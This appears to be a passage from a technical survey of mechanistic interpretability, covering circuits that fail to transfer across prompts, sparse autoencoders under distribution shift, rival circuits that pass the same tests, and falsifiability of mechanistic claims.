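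EAP-IG weights all the gradients equally, while CEAP weights each by how far the activation moved during that step. If an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1, EAP-IG gives it a score of 2.5. CEAP gives it a score of 1 because it ignores the gradient from the first step, when the activation didn't move. Across several samples from the same template, CEAP's circuits were at least as similar to each other as EAP-IG's, and often more similar.

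They then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. In GPT-2 small, the subject–verb agreement templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates in IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found similar clusters in IOI with a different method, which traces the signals that make each head attend where it does. GPT-2's circuits depended mainly on the order of the names, and Pythia's on smaller changes in wording. When the researchers translated the task, the models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. This may explain why Li and Subramani could find nearly the same heads and MLP blocks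 on every prompt of a task, since the components in a circuit can stay the same while the connections and signals between them change.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, because the task can be phrased in countless ways, and that nobody can be sure what steering a known circuit will do on an unseen template. In one of their examples, patching a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones instead. They also found that models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits, still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so it isn't clear that the models had merged the circuits for different templates.

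The conclusion may be too strong. Phrasings are unlimited, but the mechanisms may not be, and the agreement templates formed only two groups. Different connections can also carry out the same algorithm. Still, a researcher who averages over templates should first find a circuit for each one and test it on the others, and should report the proportion of each template in the mixture along with the score.

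### Simplified representations outside their training data

Explanations that simplify a component's activations can fail in the same way as circuits. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers that predict closing brackets. The training sequences had 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The trained models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and got about 75% right on deeper nesting.

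The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention head, which finds the bracket to be closed. They kept only the directions in which its inputs varied most on a sample of training data. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but diverged considerably on new ones. Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. The first simplification would therefore lead a researcher to underestimate how well the model generalises, and the second to overestimate it.

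Simplified versions of code-completion models trained on Java were also less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying a single attention head, apparently an induction head, cut agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on another language. There was no such gap on more deeply nested Java.

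Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature can matter for generalisation while accounting for little of the variation in the training data, so a method that keeps the largest variation will discard it. If so, the model uses the same mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, and the simplification was wrong from the start, but tests on familiar inputs could not reveal the error. The study covers small models and simplifies one head at a time, and the researchers expect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the divergence worse.

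### Sparse autoencoders under shift

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns an activation into a short list of active features, and a dictionary with one direction for each feature. The sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, should approximate the activation. Both the encoder and the dictionary depend on the training data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that new inputs make a model use different directions, which the dictionary's directions no longer match.

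They compare two subspaces. One contains the $r$ directions along which the model's activations on the new inputs are largest, and the other contains the $r$ main directions of the dictionary. If $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{dict}}$ are the matrices that project onto them, the "faithfulness gap" is

$$\Delta = \lVert P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The researchers prove that the avoidable loss from projecting new activations onto the dictionary's subspace lies between two fixed multiples of $\Delta^2$. Despite its name, the gap is a geometric distance and does not measure whether the features cause the model's behaviour.

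The proposed remedy, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes only the dictionary, not the model or the encoder. It first rotates the dictionary onto the new subspace, using the rotation that changes the directions least. Then it refits the directions to reconstruct a sample of new activations, with penalties for leaving the subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary. GAE needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations. It takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 small, where retraining from scratch took about 39 minutes, and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, where retraining took about 4 hours.

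The researchers tested it on web text from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to induce false statements. The table gives one of their measures, the normalised drop in the output logit when they remove the top 32 features. A larger drop means the features matter more to the output. These results are for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct an MLP block's output from its input.

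| Model and inputs | Original dictionary | Best alternative | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, newer web text | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| GPT-2 small, financial filings | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.62 |
| GPT-2 small, misleading prompts | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web text | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B, misleading prompts | 1.02 | 1.53 | 1.69 |

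Results for sparse autoencoders were similar, though retraining narrowly beat GAE on a few measures. On Llama-3.1-8B the gain was tiny, from 0.789 to 0.794.

GAE works, but probably not only for the reason the theory gives. On GPT-2 small with the misleading prompts, the rotation alone reduced the geometric gap from 7.63 to 0 but made the explanation worse, lowering the logit drop from 0.74 to 0.44. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the features matter to the output. Refitting without the rotation raised the logit drop from 0.74 to 0.85, though it left a gap of 5.88. The full method raised it to 0.96 and left a gap of 1.59.

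The repaired dictionary also may no longer support the old explanation. For a prompt that GPT-2 small completes with "American", the three top features had the same activations before and after the repair, but their combined contribution to nationality words, relative to other words, rose from −0.55 to +1.39. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can keep its activations while its meaning or effect changes. Someone who had labelled the features on ordinary text would need to recheck the labels.

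Some failures may lie in the encoder, which GAE leaves unchanged. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, the training data contains the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing combination, even with full supervision. Sparse coding, which works out the active features separately for each input instead of using a trained encoder, succeeded. If the encoder picks the wrong features, adjusting their directions afterwards can't fully fix the problem.

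### Explanations that carry over

Some explanations survive a change of inputs. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the circuits for sequence completion transferred in all nine pairs, three in each model. The variants differed in how much of the preceding sequence a model has to match before it can tell which name comes next. Longer matches were harder, and GPT-2's accuracy fell from 100% to 65%, but its circuits still transferred. This test was narrower than those for the other tasks because it varied only complexity, not syntax or vocabulary. Even when a circuit transfers, the account of what it does can be wrong. The usual account of induction, the mechanism generally thought to perform this task, did badly in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing test.

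Researchers can also look for circuits that are more likely to hold on new inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a way to find such circuits in image classifiers by leaving out components whose role is sensitive to the data. When the researchers repeated the search on shifted images of the same objects, these circuits generally changed less than those from ordinary methods. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, where both kinds of circuit varied a lot.

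Carrying an explanation over to a different model is harder to define, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five things that two models' versions of a mechanism might have in common:

- the function it performs
- the point in training at which it appears
- its position in the network
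- its relations to other components
- the region of weight space it occupies

A claim can generalise in some of these ways but not others, so researchers should specify which they mean. Induction heads are promising by these criteria because they appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they work with previous-token heads. Trott also expects a mechanism to be more general if it operates directly on tokens and helps predict the next one, rather than matching a category people invented. Sequence completion fits that description better than IOI or entity binding, which may partly explain why its circuits transferred.

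Trott tested a simpler case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four models, this attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though it appeared earlier and became stronger in the larger ones. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation in its strength. The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent, even between runs of the same model. The study measured where heads attend but did not intervene on them, so it shows that the attention pattern generalises, but not that the heads have the same function in every model.

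## Several incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

Two explanations can contradict each other and still pass every test on the same prompts. More prompts of the same kind will not show which one is right, and a researcher who stops at the first explanation that passes may never learn that the other exists.

### What makes an explanation identifiable

The idea comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data:

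$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}.$$

Suppose $y = (a+b)x$. Measurements of $x$ and $y$ can show that $a+b$ is 5, but no number of measurements can show whether $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. To find $a$, a researcher needs an extra assumption, such as $a = b$, or an experiment that changes $a$ alone.

An explanation of a network is identifiable if no incompatible explanation also meets the accepted criteria. Unlike a statistician with incomplete data, the researcher can see every weight and carry out any intervention, so the ambiguity comes from criteria loose enough for several incompatible explanations to meet.

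Two explanations are incompatible if they predict different outputs for some input and intervention that both cover. Descriptions at different levels can be compatible. On the hierarchical equality task, for example, an algorithm that mentions only the left equality omits a step of the fuller algorithm, but the two agree wherever both make a prediction. A circuit of attention heads and a circuit of neurons can also both be right. Li and Subramani criticise both kinds of circuit for their limited usefulness, not for contradicting each other.

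Whether two circuits conflict also depends on what researchers claim about them. Many different circuits can each be sufficient for a task, so claims of sufficiency don't conflict. But if two circuits barely overlap, it can't be true of both that the model does the task through that circuit's connections and that the rest matter little. A faithfulness score supports the weaker claim of sufficiency, but papers often make the stronger claim.

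### All the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then counted the explanations of these networks, which were small enough for them to check every candidate.

They searched in both orders that researchers use. Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as a sequence of logic gates. That makes more than 45,000 combinations of a circuit and a reading for one tiny network. Starting from algorithms, they looked for ways to map an algorithm's variables onto parts of the network that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such mappings, which belonged to two different algorithms, so the tests determined neither the algorithm nor its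 location.

A hand-built network with four hidden neurons shows how incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. The network outputs 1 when $a - b + c + d$ is above 0.5.

| Input | $a$: at least one is on | $b$: both are on | $c$: only the first is on | $d$: only the second is on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
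| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher zero-ablates $c$ and $d$, the remaining circuit still computes XOR, by the rule "at least one, but not both". If they ablate $a$ and $b$ instead, the circuit formed by $c$ and $d$ computes XOR by the rule "only the first, or only the second". Both circuits have perfect accuracy and no neuron in common.

The two explanations make different predictions about interventions on the intact network. Suppose the researcher sets $b$ to 1, its value on (1, 1), while the input is (1, 0). The first explanation predicts that the output will change to 0, and the second predicts no change. The total drops from 2 to 1, so the output stays at 1 and the first explanation fails. The second fails in the same way if the researcher sets $c$ to 0 instead. Each circuit is sufficient to compute XOR, but the network runs both side by side, so neither explanation describes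 how the network as a whole computes it.

A single circuit can also have incompatible readings. In the circuit of $a$ and $b$, the last step could be "$a$ and not $b$" or "$a$ differs from $b$". The two readings give different outputs only when $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, which no input produces. An interchange intervention can produce this combination by copying $b$ from (1, 1) into (0, 0). The total is then −1 and the output is 0, so "$a$ and not $b$" is correct. Many of the readings that Méloux and colleagues counted would presumably fail this kind of test, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that do nothing. But the 159 mappings had already passed interchange interventions.

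The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size. It fell when the network had to learn several logical functions instead of one, perhaps because neurons that serve several functions leave fewer alternative explanations for each function.

### Narrowing the candidates in a toy network

A series of blog posts followed up on this result with a similar toy network, also trained on XOR, to see which tests could distinguish between the surviving circuits. Several circuits performed perfectly on all four possible inputs, and many of them were not just smaller or larger versions of each other.

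| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the four inputs | Several circuits are perfect |
| Outputs with noise, or with inputs such as (0, 10) | No clear winner between the best two |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit, within their usual range | One circuit predicts the full network slightly better |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit, far outside that range | Most circuits pass |
| Changing neurons outside the circuit, within their usual range | Both of the best two pass |
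| Changing neurons outside the circuit, far outside that range | Every circuit fails |
| Patching the circuit between a clean and a corrupted run | Several circuits are perfect |
| Patching everything except the circuit | One set of neurons scores highest |

Comparing outputs alone worked even worse on a second network, trained without noise. One circuit was more robust to noise and another to unfamiliar inputs, so the choice between them depended on the test.

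The extreme interventions did not help distinguish the candidates, so a harsher test is not necessarily more informative. Interventions inside the circuit probably pushed the neurons to the flat part of their response curve, where all the candidates behave alike. Every candidate failed under interventions outside the circuit, perhaps more because the states were unnatural than because of the circuits themselves.

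The last test in the table checks whether the rest of the network can restore the right answer when the circuit carries corrupted values, and whether corrupting the rest spoils an answer that the circuit should produce alone. This test, which is similar to the completeness criterion that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI, finally picked out one set of neurons. However, several sets of connections between those neurons still had identical scores, so the tests did not determine how the neurons were wired, even though the researcher could try every possibility in this network.

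### Two circuits for indirect object identification

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. Their search method gives each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections an on/off switch and trains all the switches together. The training rewards a circuit for solving the task when every other connection carries zero, having few connections, and leaving a remainder that can't solve the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its connections.

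On IOI, this produced two circuits that preferred the right name on every prompt.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of everything else | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It is small, but about twice the roughly 46 connections that two random circuits of the same sizes would share. On eight other tests of grammar and code completion, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies from 91% to 100%.

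The two circuits overlap much more in their components. They share 64% of the heads, MLP blocks and other nodes that appear in either circuit, though random selections of the same sizes would share about 54%. So the circuits differ mainly in the connections between components.

Without the penalty, when the researchers changed only the random starting point of the search, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%. They warn that a researcher could mistake this overlap for stability, but it does show that the search tends to select some connections when nothing steers it away from them.

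### Why the remainder fails

The last row of the table is puzzling. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections in place, but what remains picks the right name less than half the time, even though circuit B works perfectly alone.

The 96 connections that both circuits use are probably part of the answer. Removing a few important connections can disable an otherwise intact circuit. When Chen and colleagues removed three connections from their IOI circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%.

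The remainder also contains about 30,000 connections that belong to neither circuit. Circuit B worked when all of these were set to zero. Adding connections to a working circuit can break it, because its components then receive different inputs and some of the added signals may favour the wrong name, as the negative name mover heads do.

Finally, the training selected circuits because the rest of the model fails without them. Such a circuit could be the mechanism that the model depends on, or a set of connections whose removal disrupts the rest of the network. The 46% result is consistent with both explanations.

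Whichever reason matters most, the result is evidence against two independent mechanisms running in parallel. In the four-neuron network, removing $a$ and $b$ leaves $c$ and $d$ working as before. In GPT-2, circuits A and B each suffice in isolation, but removing A from the full model does not leave B working.

### Twenty circuits and three connections

Chen and colleagues next repeated the search until they had 20 IOI circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6% and about 930 connections each. Together the circuits used 7,382 different connections, only 11 of which appeared in all 20. They conclude that the search does not converge on a common core.

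However, the circuits do seem to share a tiny core. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,000 connections, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did. The 11 shared connections alone also produced the right answer on over 90% of IOI prompts.

From these 11, the researchers extracted a circuit of only three connections, which was right on 86.7% of prompts. The input feeds the first MLP block, that block feeds one head in a late layer, and the head feeds the output. The connection into the head supplies only what the head copies, not the signals that determine where it attends.

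This detail suggests that the circuit gets the right answer by counting names. Without those signals, the head should attend equally to every word so far. Wang and colleagues had classified it as one of two negative name movers, which lower the logit of any name they attend to. In the IOI sentence, it would lower the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer.

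Removing any one of the three connections from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues take the first result as evidence that no single connection is indispensable. But the connections form a chain, so removing one already breaks it. The drop after a second removal must involve other routes that use these connections, and the three-connection circuit does not include those routes.

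When the researchers excluded all three connections from the search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the usual mixture of prompts. But they found good circuits when they searched separately on prompts that name "Mary" first and prompts that name "John" first. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's circuits depend on the order of the names. Some circuits that seem to be competing explanations may therefore be parts of the model that handle different prompts.

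### Whether the rivals exist in normal operation

Chen and colleagues say that their rival circuits, unlike backup heads, are already present and active when the model runs normally. The circuits' connections do carry signals in the intact model, but so does every other connection. The claim requires evidence that the model normally computes the answer the way each isolated circuit does, which the experiments don't provide.

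One reason for doubt is that Circuit A runs with over 96% of the connections set to zero, so its components receive inputs very unlike their usual ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of how zeros can mislead. In a small Qwen model choosing between two capital cities, zero-ablating 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about the city in question.

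Chen and colleagues' comparisons suggest that fewer competing explanations pass stricter or more natural tests. They reran ACDC, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. They also used Edge Pruning, another method that trains switches, with two different goals.

| Method on IOI | Average size | In every circuit | In at least one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
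| ACDC, values from other prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Edge Pruning, choose the right name | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, match all output probabilities | 499 | 226 | 787 |

When ACDC used values from other prompts, about half of a typical circuit appeared in every run, compared with 14% when it used zeros. Edge Pruning also used values from other prompts, but its circuits still varied a lot when they only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. Requiring them to match the model's full output raised the shared portion of an average circuit from 11% to 45%. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to extra connections that preserve the overall output instead of doing the task. That may be partly right, but an explanation of the model should arguably account for more than which of two names it ranks higher.

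The 32,500 trained switches are another reason for doubt, because a search over that many may assemble a route to the right answer that the intact model never takes. Running the same search on a model with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the search itself. Another useful check would be to run the intact model, replace only the signals on one circuit's connections with signals from a corrupted prompt, and see whether the answer changes as expected if the model uses that circuit.

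The paper also offers a mathematical argument that rivals are to be expected. It treats each connection's effect on the output as a fixed vector, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' vectors. It then divides the possible sums into bins of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than bins, two circuits must fall into the same bin and have nearly the same effect. With $E$ connections in total, $s$ in each circuit, and effects no larger than $B$, this is certain when

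$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of outputs measured on each. A further condition ensures that the two circuits overlap little.

The argument makes rival explanations plausible but doesn't prove that they exist for GPT-2. The proof counts one connection per head or MLP block, which gives $E = 156$ and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Even with two bins per measurement, 156 prompts give as many bins as circuits, so the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits share a bin. Sharing a bin also shows only that two circuits agree with each other; the theorem assumes that they agree with the full model.

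### Different circuits with the same computation

Two circuits with little in common may not be rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task, in which a model must continue a sequence like "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". The researchers filled the sequences with words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a condition that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models.

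The models seemed to use largely the same mechanism for rare and common words, although the circuits found for each frequency band differed and those for rarer words were larger. Connections found only on one band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the models' internal states were also interchangeable between bands. The researchers call the misleading appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization".

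To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the same tests then detected differences in both circuits and behaviour. The main result is still limited because the tests could miss advantages smaller than one to three percentage points and did not cover differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

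The comparison also depends on which connections researchers keep when they run a circuit. If they keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only those ACDC chose, accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points. This hides differences between circuits, because each one then contains much more than the search selected.

Yavuz found another kind of variety that does not imply rival mechanisms. The study used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing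 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

Separate subsets of neurons can each reverse the right answer's lead without being rival mechanisms, because many neurons each contributed a little and their effects mostly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons reverse it, so the 12 can be split into three separate subsets that work. If the lead is 7.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data.

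Rai and colleagues showed that one faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms, so there can be more or fewer mechanisms than circuits.

### The dispute over uniqueness

Some philosophers and researchers would not expect a single best explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts people start with and what they want to do. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its performance. This is a good reason to accept several explanations at different levels, but not explanations that contradict each other about the same intervention, because at most one of those can be right about it, whatever people use them for.

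The pragmatic view goes further and judges an explanation by what people can do with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this view as treating two theories as equivalent for practical purposes if they lead to the same predictions and interventions. A circuit that lets researchers reliably steer a model would then be valuable even if nobody can prove it is the model's "true" computation. Méloux and colleagues accept that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but they think non-identifiability is a problem for anyone who expects interpretability to provide understanding.

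The main objection is that researchers can only check the predictions they have thought to test. For example, someone who has tested a network only on small sums has no practical reason to prefer the addition rule to the lookup table, even though the two explanations differ on 12 + 5. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) lists false positives and explanations that fail to transfer among the field's problems, and cites the argument by Méloux and colleagues that both stem from non-identifiability.

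Attempts to control a network can fail for the same reason, even when the inputs don't change. Suppose an output of 1 from the four-neuron network represented a dangerous behaviour. A researcher who had found only the circuit of $a$ and $b$ might ablate it and expect the behaviour to stop, but $c$ and $d$ would continue to produce it.

A pragmatist could correctly reply that these are failures of prediction and control, so they already fail the pragmatic standard. That standard is then much harder to meet than a successful steering experiment suggests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that undisciplined pragmatism can let researchers claim success on easy substitutes and avoid harder questions about generalisation.

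The same paper proposes "affordance-based identifiability", which judges a representation by which questions about interventions it can be used to answer and by what stays the same across conditions, rather than by whether it recovers the model's original variables. In the earlier example, $a$ and $b$ are not identifiable but their sum is. The sum is enough to predict $y$ for any $x$, but not to predict the effect of changing $a$ to 0. A researcher with several surviving explanations can likewise rely on the predictions they share, and look for an experiment where they predict different results before relying on any other prediction.

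## How a mechanistic claim stops being falsifiable

A claim about a mechanism is falsifiable if researchers can name in advance a test result that would count against it. For example, Wang and colleagues claimed that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small receive the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. This is falsifiable because patching in a different name at the same position could have changed the model's answer a lot. The claim that these heads "play a role" in the task is compatible with almost anything they might do.

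Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and that this had sometimes led to illusory progress. They meant methods that highlight the "important" parts of an input or describe what single neurons respond to. A heatmap over a photograph may suggest how a network recognises a dog without committing anyone to a prediction. In a 2021 tutorial with the same title, Morcos and Leavitt accepted that understanding needs intuition, but warned that unverified intuition can mislead. They quoted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that an unfalsifiable statement is not about reality.

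*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes falsifiability part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must also concern the network itself, refer to real parts of it and trace a causal chain. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for requiring falsifiability in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. An engineer who wants to repair a model needs a claim about which part to change and what should happen afterwards. They think causal methods come closer to supplying such claims than heatmaps do, but still often fall short. Intervening on a feature may change several behaviours or have different effects on similar inputs, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

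Some of these faults leave a claim falsifiable. If a feature supposedly controls refusal in every context, finding that steering with it fails on half the prompts shows the claim to be false. The claim starts to become unfalsifiable when researchers find a way to keep it despite that result.

An explanation can also be falsifiable without being mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count even a simple clustering of a network's inputs as falsifiable, since researchers can check how well the clusters predict the network's behaviour. But the clustering doesn't meet their definition of a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't identify causes.

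### What a failed test refutes

A test never examines a claim about a mechanism alone. Let $H$ be the claim, $A_1$ to $A_n$ the auxiliary assumptions behind the test, and $O$ the predicted result:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O.$$

If $O$ doesn't occur, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

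For an interchange intervention, $H$ might be that a network stores whether two objects are equal and uses this to answer. The auxiliary assumptions include that the researcher picked the right layer, that the alignment map can express the network's encoding, that training found a good map, and that later layers treat the patched state normally. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are linear and rarely active. Some designs also assume that a feature is seldom both weak and important. If a search with a sparse autoencoder finds no feature for deception, the model may have none, or it may have one that violates these assumptions.

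Researchers can still refute a claim if they test the auxiliary assumptions separately. The claim becomes unfalsifiable when they can revise any assumption after every failed test.

Unfalsifiability differs from underdetermination, in which several rival explanations fit the results. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that learned from texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Both readings fit all the training data, but each is falsifiable, and a better experiment, using a sentence about a female doctor, could refute one of them. A third reading, that the neuron represents "doctor" in whatever sense the context requires, would survive any sentence, so it has to be reworded before an experiment can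 test it.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

An alignment map that can be any invertible function is the clearest case of an auxiliary assumption with no limits. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm that performs a network's task, some such map matches the network to it perfectly.

| Assumption | What it requires | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one | Holds for text and digital images, but not for networks that accept any real number |
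| Injectivity | Different inputs produce different states at every layer | ReLU and narrow layers can merge inputs. A separate proof shows that transformers almost surely avoid this, but only with random weights |
| Surjectivity | At every layer, some state leads to each possible output, without ties | A language model may be unable to rank certain tokens first, though this seems rare in practice |
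| Matching order | The network has room for every variable in the right order, plus a spare neuron in each layer | A shallow network has no room for an algorithm with many successive steps |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task on every input | Few real models do |

The last assumption also limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. A network that adds does not match an algorithm that multiplies, because their outputs differ even without an intervention. Researchers usually want to tell apart algorithms that do give the same outputs, and the theorem covers all of these.

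The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. For example, in the hierarchical equality task, the algorithm's variable could be "left pair equal" and the layer could have two coordinates after the map. Each input produces a different layer state, so we can number the inputs and have the map write that number in both coordinates. The state for input 17 goes to (17, 17) and the state for input 42 goes to (42, 42), so each coordinate identifies the entire input.

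A researcher then swaps the first coordinate from input 42 into input 17, which gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so the map can assign it to any unused state of the network. The pair also contains everything needed to run the algorithm, which takes the left equality from input 42 and the rest from input 17. If the algorithm's answer is "true", the map assigns the pair to an unused state that makes the network output "true". Surjectivity guarantees that such states exist, and there are infinitely more of them than possible swaps. On a real computer, which rounds activations, the supply is finite but still enormous. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to record earlier values.

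In this construction, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output, because the map carries out the algorithm. The claim that some invertible map matches the network to the algorithm is therefore true of every network that meets the assumptions, whatever its mechanism, so no interchange intervention could falsify it. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow every map, the test can't show whether the network uses the algorithm.

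### Perfect matches in untrained models

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps built from small invertible neural networks, whose size they could vary.

One set of experiments used the IOI task and four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA, so guessing would be right half the time. Only the two larger models learn this task in training, yet all four reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% with random weights. The trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task, could also be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training. The researchers suspect that the states of these small models become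 concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder to extract.

The largest model learned to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only as training advanced, and the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Randomly initialised MLPs gave a similar result on hierarchical equality, with an IIA of over 80% for the most complex map.

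Matching an untrained model shows that the test accepts a mechanism that isn't there. Another experiment shows that it also accepts the wrong mechanism in a trained network. The input consists of three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the second pair is equal and at least one of the other pairs is too. One algorithm checks "first and second pairs equal" and "second and third pairs equal", then combines the results with "or". The other checks "second pair equal" and "first or third pair equal", then combines them with "and". The researchers trained one network to use each algorithm, so they knew the right answer. These are the approximate IIAs in the second layer:

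| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | IIA, right algorithm | IIA, wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" steps, then "or" | Linear | 1 | 0.75 |
| Two "and" steps, then "or" | Non-linear | 1 | Almost 1 |
| Final step is "and" | Linear | 1 | 0.65 |
| Final step is "and" | Non-linear | 1 | 1 |

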